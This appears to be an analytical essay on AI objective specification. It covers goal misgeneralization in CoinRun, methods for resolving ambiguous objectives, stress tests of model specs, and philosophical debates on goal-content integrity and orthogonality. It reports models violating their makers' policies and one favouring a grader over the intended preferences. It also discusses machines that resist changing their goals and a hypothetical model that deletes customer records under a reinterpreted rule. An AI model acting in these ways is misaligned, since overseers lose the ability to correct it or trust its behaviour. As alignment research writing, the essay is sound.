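The method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, or *heads*. Each head must label the training pictures correctly. Training also uses unlabelled pictures from the new setting, such as cows on sand, and pushes the heads' predictions on them towards statistical independence. Lee and colleagues chose independence over simply rewarding disagreement because two heads that always gave opposite answers could both be relying on the background. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. A single label for a cow in the desert would be enough to choose between a head that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background.

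They tested this on photographs of water birds and land birds. In training, water birds always appeared against water and land birds against land. The score is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the classifier handles worst:

| Method, with two heads or networks | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two networks trained separately | 34.8% |
| The same, with the better one chosen using labels | 36.0% |
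| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between the separately trained networks hardly helped, because neither had learned to use the bird to classify images. With 4 labels from the new setting, DivDis did better than two methods that used 128 labels for further training. It was less successful on a dataset of celebrity faces, where its worst-group accuracy was 55%. A rival method reached 81% when researchers tuned it using labels for the misleading feature, but only 41% without those labels.

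Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that the method depends heavily on the unlabelled pictures. They compared DivDis with D-BAT, which trains a second classifier to disagree with the first on every unlabelled picture. Suppose the first classifier has learned the background. If half the new animals are on their usual background, a classifier based on the animal will agree with it half the time, which is the pattern DivDis is designed to find. If every new animal is on the wrong background, the animal classifier will disagree every time, as D-BAT requires. Away from its ideal mix, each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy. To choose the right method, designers would have to know how often the misleading feature goes with the right answer in the new setting, which is part of what they are trying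 to find out.

Benoit and colleagues also found that using the second-best network and pretraining could lower the score by up to 20 points. They could choose unlabelled data so that one type of network learned the intended task while another did no better than guessing, or so that the reverse happened. Training more than two classifiers did not meaningfully improve results, which is a serious limit for objectives because they may be ambiguous in many ways at once. Ten independent yes-or-no ambiguities allow 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 readings, and a method that finds only two of those readings will probably miss the right one.

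### The coin and the right-hand wall

Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to an agent that acts. CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and is rewarded for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was moved, they often ran past it to the end of the level. The reward had been correct on every training level, but "get the coin" and "go right" fitted those levels equally well.

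Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in the usual way and then let it explore 50 levels with the coin in random places, without any reward. Their algorithm, ACE, compared images from these levels with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person looked at one picture typical of each and chose the coin. The agent then practised for another 100,000 steps, using the chosen function as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues also tested a "prudent" agent that, without a person's choice, maximised the average of the two functions, much as Dewey's learner would if it considered both equally likely.

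| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.7% |

The standard agent did only slightly better than one that blindly moved right. The best ACE agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, which an agent whose only goal was to go right would not do. So a single human choice changed what the agent pursued. But it still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The comparison also isn't quite even, because the standard agent had no practice on the new levels. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes it hard for others to check why it worked.

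More varied training can solve this problem without a new algorithm. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. To vary the training this way, designers have to know that the coin's position matters, whereas ACE found the ambiguity from unlabelled images.

All these experiments used the same kind of images before and after the change. Cows on sand and coins in new places separate features that used to go together, but the network can already represent both. None of the experiments gave an agent a new account of what cows or coins are. They therefore test how to extend an objective to new cases, which is easier than identifying what its terms refer to in a new world model.

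### Objectives in ordinary language

Developers now state much of what they want from language models in ordinary English documents, such as Claude's Constitution at Anthropic and the Model Spec at OpenAI. According to Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, the constitution includes a provision that Claude should avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions. The Model Spec covers conflicting instructions, risky situations, honesty, style and much else. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call it a living document, which OpenAI revises as it gets feedback and finds new cases.

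A programmer who had to write "avoid irreversible actions" as a utility function would need a list of states and a way to tell which ones can't be reversed. A constitution can leave this out because the model has already learned, from a huge amount of text, that people can't usually unsend an email or bring back a felled tree. The specification can be short because the model's concepts give its words meaning, but it therefore depends on a large world model that it doesn't contain.

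Borrowing also makes the text's meaning depend on who applies it. Developers use these documents to shape training, often with other language models as graders. The grader applies its concept of a word like "irreversible" when it decides what to reward, and the model in training applies its own when it extends the lesson to new cases. If these concepts differ, the writers' concept may match neither.

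### Stress tests

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations that such texts don't settle. They began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

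Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models disagreed with one another in over 70,000.

Disagreement between companies isn't surprising, since they train their models on different texts. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Model Spec. Three language models judged each answer, and an answer failed if most of them found that it broke the spec or that its compliance was unclear. Each row of the table covers 1,000 scenarios:

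| Scenarios | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column shows that all five models failed more often when their answers differed widely, even though varied answers should make it more likely that at least one is acceptable. In a finer comparison, the rate rose from 0.7% where the OpenAI models disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of problems in the text, and they found examples of principles that conflict, such as assuming good intentions and avoiding harm. But some of the scenarios may just be hard, and a difficult request could make models both disagree and fail even if the text were perfectly clear.

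Disagreements among the judges are better evidence about meaning, because all three read the same text and the same answers. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged this acceptable because nothing in the curriculum was false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement of factual accuracy. Both readings of "factual" are reasonable, and the judges had to choose between them using concepts they brought to the text.

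Sometimes the spec was clear but incomplete. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested legal ways of staying safe, while others simply refused. The judges passed all the answers. Some were clearly better than others, but the spec only separated acceptable answers from unacceptable ones and didn't rank the acceptable ones.

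In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) argue that testing models is an indirect way to find faults in a specification. Models may disagree because their training differed, and outsiders don't know which version of the specification shaped a given model. If every model resolves a contradiction the same way, comparing them won't reveal it.

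Xie and colleagues instead examined the text of the 2026 Model Spec. Each section has one of five levels of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. They extracted 405 rules, each with a condition and a requirement, and sorted them into 32 groups of related rules at the same level. They then used a language model to look for conflicting pairs. A pair counted as conflicting only if there was a concrete situation in which both rules apply and no response satisfies both, even given the examples and exceptions elsewhere in the spec.

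The search produced 13 candidates, and people confirmed five. In one, a user supplies code with a syntax error and asks only for explanatory comments, in a reply containing nothing but code. The model can't follow both the rule against changing what the user didn't ask to change and the rule that code meant for use should run. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally.

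The method found just five contradictions among 405 rules, but it tests only for contradictions. It wouldn't detect that "factual" has two reasonable readings, or that two permitted answers differ in quality. It also uses a language model to interpret the rules, so it might miss a conflict for the same reason other models do.

People can use such findings to revise the text. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a routine for revising documents that models use to classify conversations. Models from different companies apply the document to real conversations. When they disagree, an AI traces the disagreement to a particular section and drafts a correction for a person to accept, reject or redirect. The models must come from different companies because related models may misread a passage in the same way, and the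 routine can't detect a misreading that all the models share. This is a practical way of asking the designers, with disagreement between models triggering the question, so no single model has to recognize that a passage is unclear.

### Understanding and pursuing

There is a good case that language models have solved much of the problem of telling a machine what we mean. Petersen argued that pursuing even a slightly abstract goal requires too many details for anyone to program in advance. A language model can supply many of those details. Someone who orders paperclips from one doesn't need to add that they should be bigger than 20 nanometres, and the model can ask what they are for if it isn't sure. It doesn't need a formula for working out what "paperclip" refers to under a new theory of physics, because people kept using the word after they learned about atoms and quarks, and the model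 learned from what they wrote.

The main reply is that understanding an instruction doesn't guarantee following it. The late o3 checkpoint in the reward-seeking experiments could tell the leadership's preferences from the grader's, and it often followed the grader's. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports that all 16 models tested did things that their own makers' usage policies prohibit. The violation rate ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3, and nine of the models committed violations in most runs. Some of these violations may come from misunderstanding. Testers could check by separately asking each model whether the policy allows what it did. If the model says the policy doesn't, better definitions are unlikely to fix the problem.

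Understanding does make it easier to train a model to follow instructions, because graders can compare its behaviour with the text. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* finds large improvements between generations. The violation rate for Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% with Sonnet 4.6, and the rate for the Model Spec fell from 11.7% with GPT-4o to 3.6% with GPT-5.2. But these figures measure only how often behaviour matched the text in situations that testers produced. The CoinRun agent's behaviour also matched its reward on every kind of level it had trained on, even though it had learned a different objective.

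The case that meaning is solved is also strongest for ordinary requests. A powerful optimiser has a reason to look for unusual cases, where even capable judges reading the same words disagree about a quarter of the time or more. The borrowed concepts also depend on which model supplies them. Suppose one model treats deleting a customer's records as irreversible. Its successor knows more about data recovery and treats the deletion as reversible, because a specialist could probably restore the files at great expense. Nobody has edited the rule against irreversible actions, but the successor will delete records that the earlier model would have left alone.

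## Is a refined objective still the same objective?

The rule against irreversible actions kept its wording when a newer model began deleting customers' records. Whether the objective changed depends on what the rule required before. Perhaps "irreversible" always meant that nobody could restore the files at any price, and the older model was wrong about data recovery. Perhaps nobody had decided whether a deletion is irreversible when recovery is ruinously expensive, and the newer model decided it. Or perhaps the rule clearly protected records that a customer couldn't afford to restore, and the newer model follows a different rule.

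The same things can happen to a machine with an order to make as many paperclips as possible, where a paperclip has to be able to hold ten sheets of paper:

- **Learning** more about a fixed target. The machine assumes that plastic clips are too weak. It then tests one, finds that it holds ten sheets, and starts making plastic clips.
- **Settling** what had been undecided. The machine invents a clip that holds ten sheets once and then loses its grip. The order doesn't specify whether single-use clips count. Somebody, perhaps the machine, decides that they do.
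- **Switching** to another target. The machine starts making clips that it knows can hold only two sheets, and counts those.

We can tell whether a refinement changes the objective by comparing the machine's new ranking with the one its old objective gives under the true facts. The old objective already ranked a working plastic clip above no clip, so in that case the machine has only corrected a factual mistake. It didn't rank 300 single-use clips against 100 lasting ones, so ranking them adds to the objective. It ranked 100 working clips above 1,000 two-sheet ones, and the machine now reverses that ranking, so the objective has changed.

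Settling comparisons that the old ranking left open produces a new ranking that agrees with the old one everywhere else, so whether the objective has changed is partly a matter of definition. But it can matter a great deal in practice, because two machines with the same order could settle those comparisons differently and then compete for the same wire.

Bostrom distinguishes changing a goal from changing one's "beliefs or interpretations" of it. His example of a real change is somebody who decides to have a child and doesn't yet value the child for its own sake, but expects to later.

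### The finality argument

Many writers on AI risk think that a rational machine would not switch goals. Totschnig calls their reasoning the *finality argument*. A rational agent has a final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, and it judges every action by that goal, including changing the goal itself. A clip maximiser will therefore keep its goal, for the same reason that Hibbard's agent wouldn't rewrite its utility function. In another version, an agent would need a higher goal to justify the change, and by definition no goal ranks above the final one. If the argument is right, a rational machine will never abandon its final goal, whether that goal is absurd or is to serve humanity.

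Bostrom calls the resulting motive *goal-content integrity* and lists exceptions. An agent might change its goal to win the trust of partners who can inspect it, or because others care what its goals are. It might want to have different values. It might also delete part of its utility function to save memory, if that part will probably never affect a choice.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes an AI that switches to a different goal because the switch serves its old one. A more powerful AI orders a paperclip maximiser to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximiser compares the two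 outcomes and rewrites its goal.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that dropping a goal is never a failure of instrumental rationality, which requires only that agents take suitable means to the goals they have. On this view, a machine meets that requirement if it takes suitable means to make paperclips while it has the goal of making them. Once it drops the goal, the requirement no longer applies to making paperclips.

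A critic in the LessWrong discussion *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she will lose the goal before she finishes unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic thinks she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent one.

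The answer depends on how an agent scores the future. Suppose the agent can either make 10 clips tomorrow, or switch tonight to collecting dust and collect 1,000 specks tomorrow.

| How the machine judges tomorrow | Keep the goal | Switch tonight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it has tonight | 10 | 0 | keep |
| By whichever goal it has tomorrow | 10 | 1,000 | switch |
| By counting failures at goals it still has | 0 failures | 0 failures | indifferent |

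Marian's critic assumes the rule in the top row. In the discussion, Southan argues only that the switch isn't irrational, not that the machine would want it, which fits the rule in the bottom row. A commenter notes that agents using the middle rule would rush to give themselves very easy goals.

A utility function that counts clips gives the top row, because each clip adds to the total whether or not anyone still wants it. The finality argument therefore works for an agent with such a function. But designers who build another kind of agent can't rely on rationality alone to keep its goal unchanged.

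Even an AI built to maximise paperclips can lose its goal. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) replies to Totschnig from a computer science perspective and points out that every agent has an imperfect model of the world, so it may change its utility function without expecting to.

The machine may also accept the risk knowingly. Suppose a software update would let it make 10% more clips but might leave it with a goal that produces none. It should install the update if the risk is below 1/11, or about 9%. If it estimates the risk at 1% when the true figure is 50%, it will install the update even though refusing would produce more clips on average.

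Dennis adds that real agents probably won't be pure maximisers. Calculating the best action takes too long, so they may accept one that is good enough, or follow rules that override the expected score. Such agents might sometimes change their utility functions on purpose.

### The same words

None of these switches happens because the machine has come to understand its goal better. Totschnig's main objection to the finality argument is that an agent's understanding of its goal will probably change as it learns. The agent understands its goal in terms of its picture of the world, and even technical terms depend on theories that may change, as his examples of the metre and phlogiston were meant to show.

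A defender can reply that the goal is still nominally the same, since the machine's instruction is always "maximise the number of paperclips", and that designers who word it wisely may keep some control over the result. Totschnig disagrees. He thinks designers can't anticipate how a superhuman machine will understand their words, because people have held very different world views and the machine's might be stranger than any of them. He concludes that the machine will, for all practical purposes, determine its own goal. Philosophers since Kant have called this autonomy, whereas engineers usually use the word to mean only that a machine can work unsupervised.

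Totschnig is right that keeping an objective's wording does little to guarantee that the objective stays the same. A machine that calls two-sheet clips "paperclips" has switched targets without changing the words, while one that replaces "carbon" with "nucleus with six protons" may still have the same target. But our inability to predict how a machine will interpret its goal doesn't mean that the machine chooses that goal. The king who ordered gold in the year 1000 couldn't have predicted what chemists would discover about it, but on Kripke's view their discoveries didn't change his order.

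Totschnig's description fits the single-use clips better, because there the machine's decision adds something to the order. The machine can't use the finality argument to make that decision. Suppose it has wire for either 100 lasting clips or 300 single-use ones. Under its present goal, it should avoid any change that would lead to fewer clips, but nobody has decided whether 300 single-use clips count as more than 100 lasting ones. It also can't ignore single-use clips in the meantime, because that would settle the question by treating them as worthless.

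So Totschnig's argument about meaning supports learning and settling, but it doesn't give the machine a reason to overturn a ranking that its objective already contains.

Dennis traces part of the dispute to two senses of "goal". A utility function refers to some measurable quantity, so whoever writes one has already decided what to measure. In ordinary speech a goal is more abstract, even one as simple as making paperclips. Bostrom seems to imagine a machine with a rigid, measurable standard for paperclips, while Petersen and Totschnig doubt that a superintelligence could be unable to rethink such a standard. Dennis also finds such a machine hard to imagine, but isn't convinced that this makes it impossible.

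### Does a goal need a reason?

Totschnig has a further argument, which he considers incontrovertible, and it concerns switching objectives rather than refining them. He argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only because it serves some value, and that a goal that serves no value is "irrelevant and moot". So it would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it.

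Those goals depend on where values come from. Values might be part of the objective world, or come from reason, evolution or the agent's own will. Totschnig expects a general AI to change its original goal on any of these views, but it isn't obvious why it would on the last one. If value comes from the machine's will, and its will is already set on clips, its search for the source of value may lead it back to clips.

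The more general difficulty is that a machine can know its goal has no justification and still pursue it. The machine might learn that it was given the goal of making paperclips only because a stationery company happened to build it, believe that every philosopher would call this a poor reason, and keep making paperclips.

Häggström examines a similar argument by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. They argue against what Bostrom calls the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon distinguish *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has, from *general* intelligence, which covers every kind of thinking people do. A superintelligence has to exceed us in nearly all of these kinds of thinking, including ethics. They argue that it would therefore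 surely see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and revise its goal.

Häggström accepts that a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips could reflect on that goal. But to decide whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it needs a standard of "better", and until it changes its goal, that standard is the number of paperclips. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to win at Go can consider the claim that killing people is bad. The claim may be false if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", and if it means "violates the Ten Commandments", the machine can accept it without giving it any weight in its decisions.

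The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise a worthier goal than making paperclips. Häggström answered that its goal would then have been broader all along, roughly "make paperclips until you find something worthier". On this account, an AI that seems to switch goals has kept its original goal and learned something new.

Someone could use this reply to explain away any change of goal by adding an "until" to the description of the old one, even if the machine switched to making staples because of a faulty memory chip. The reply is informative only if the broader goal could have been found beforehand, for instance in the code or in the machine's earlier choices. Dewey's value learner meets this condition because its rule for weighing utility functions is fixed from the start.

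Häggström also admits that the reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals like maximising paperclips are possible. Such goals might be impossible if three claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and is sceptical of it but does not rule it out.

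Bostrom's defence of orthogonality doesn't require Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate. Perhaps some moral beliefs do motivate, but a strong enough desire for paperclips could still outweigh them, or a highly intelligent agent might never acquire them. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, so a highly intelligent agent could still lack something that full rationality requires.

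### Can an agent learn a final goal?

Petersen raises a puzzle he calls *Hume's dilemma*. Suppose a paperclip maximiser adjusts its final goal. If it has a reason for the change, it has some background standard that the old goal failed to meet, and that standard was its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. So it seems nobody can learn a final goal.

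People seem to change their values for the better. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, we think that his values have changed and that he is better for it. Saying that he wanted happiness all along and only found a better way to get it is a weak explanation, because "happiness" is too vague to have guided him.

Petersen's answer draws on *specificationism*, the view that practical reasoning often involves making an abstract end more concrete. The standard for doing this well is *coherence*, or how well an agent's possible goals, plans and beliefs fit together. Petersen thinks this standard has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself. For example, a specification that both requires and prohibits clips under 20 nanometres long is incoherent, so the machine has to revise it. The machine also has to give up making clips from a material it believes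 doesn't exist.

This avoids the dilemma, which overlooks the possibility of settling a question the goal left open. A decision about whether single-use clips count can be based on reasons even if no hidden goal already contained the answer. But more than one answer is often coherent. A machine that counts single-use clips and one that doesn't could both have consistent goals.

Petersen then tries to show that coherence leads to ethics. He accepts that coherence may not be enough, since one can imagine a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. So he adds some beliefs about personal identity.

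Petersen starts with Hortense, a character from the philosopher Sharon Street who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic, but knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel. So she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent must be able to count on its future selves.

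It may be unclear which programs count as a software agent's future selves, because anyone can copy or split a program. Bostrom suggests that it may be better to identify such agents by the values they carry forward, which he calls *teleological threads*. Petersen extends this back to the machine's designers. They aimed the machine at their goals, just as it aims its successors at its own, so it should interpret its order by what they wanted, which was useful paperclips. The designers' goals are connected with other people's, so the machine will look for coherence among everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

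The backward step, from the AI to its designers, is the weak one. A clip maximiser wants its successors to want clips because that leads to more clips. Serving its designers' other goals produces no extra clips, so goal-content integrity gives it no reason to serve them. If shared values define a thread, people who prefer bridges to clips also belong to a different thread from the maximiser.

Petersen replies that there are no sharp lines between threads while the machine is still working out its goal. This is a good reason to consult the designers' purposes about single-use clips, but a much weaker reason to give up steel for somebody's bridge if the order already ranks more clips above a bridge. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30%.

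### Do some goals go better with intelligence?

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes orthogonality in a weak sense, to mean roughly that making a system very intelligent doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. A stronger form adds that bizarre goals create no special difficulty, so a very intelligent paperclip maximiser would be no harder to build than any other system with an equally simple goal.

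*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values. It argues that evolved intelligence is full of values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and it therefore considers the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. This may be a fair account of organisms, but a machine rewarded in training for making paperclips could also have learned mainly what helps it make them. Its intelligence would then be full of values too, but they would not be our values.

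*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible and argues only against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. It builds on Jessica Taylor's *obliqueness thesis*, which holds that agents don't divide cleanly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. On this view, agents' values tend to change as they become more intelligent, but they don't all end up with the same values.

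One argument for obliqueness is that an agent states its values in terms of its ontology, and a more intelligent agent usually has a better ontology. This is a good argument for learning and settling, since when de Blanc's agent discovered a fifth square in its corridor, it had to decide how to treat squares that its old objective had never ranked. But a new ontology doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to reverse a ranking it already had.

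Another argument is that different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choices. Suppose a machine that makes clips has time to open only one of two drawers. One drawer contains wire, which is steel if it is in the left drawer and brass if it is in the right. The machine assigns equal probability to each drawer and values a steel clip at 2 and a brass one at 1, so opening the left drawer is worth 1 and the right 0.5. A second machine values all clips at 1 but assigns a probability of 2/3 to the wire being on the left, so the drawers are worth 2/3 and 1/3. The two machines will always make the same choice between these drawers. If a machine's choices change, then, an observer may be unable to tell from them whether it has learned something or switched objectives. It could still have done only one of these, and its designers might discover which by examining how it works.

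The post goes further than obliqueness and argues that competition favours agents that value intelligence for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser has to translate "paperclip" into each new account of physics and resist modifications that would make its motives more adaptable. Its rivals don't have to do either, so they could grow faster, and even a small difference could add up. If a rival and the maximiser start at the same size, but the rival grows by 5% a year and the maximiser by 4.9%, the rival will be about 2.6 times as large after a thousand years.

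The maximiser could avoid this by defeating every rival early. The post calls this the strongest objection, and replies that keeping power would still require ever more intelligence. That seems plausible, but a machine can become more intelligent in order to make more clips. Critics of the post also object that even strong orthogonality is a claim about what a skilled designer could build, not about which minds competition would produce.

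Selection can change which goals are common without changing any agent's goal. If the clip machines lose their wire to machines that value intelligence, the goal of making clips may become rare even if no clip machine's goal ever changed.

The post also cites humans as evidence that goals broaden as intelligence grows. An urge to explore the next valley led people to map the cosmic microwave background. But it is hard to say whether the urge was always to explore the unknown, was never specific enough to exclude the cosmos, or was replaced by a new one.

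According to the post, it would count against its view if increasingly capable models perfectly preserved their literal training targets through major changes in ontology. To test this, researchers would need to know what the target implied about the new cases. For example, a model that starts making single-use clips has abandoned its target only if the target excluded them.
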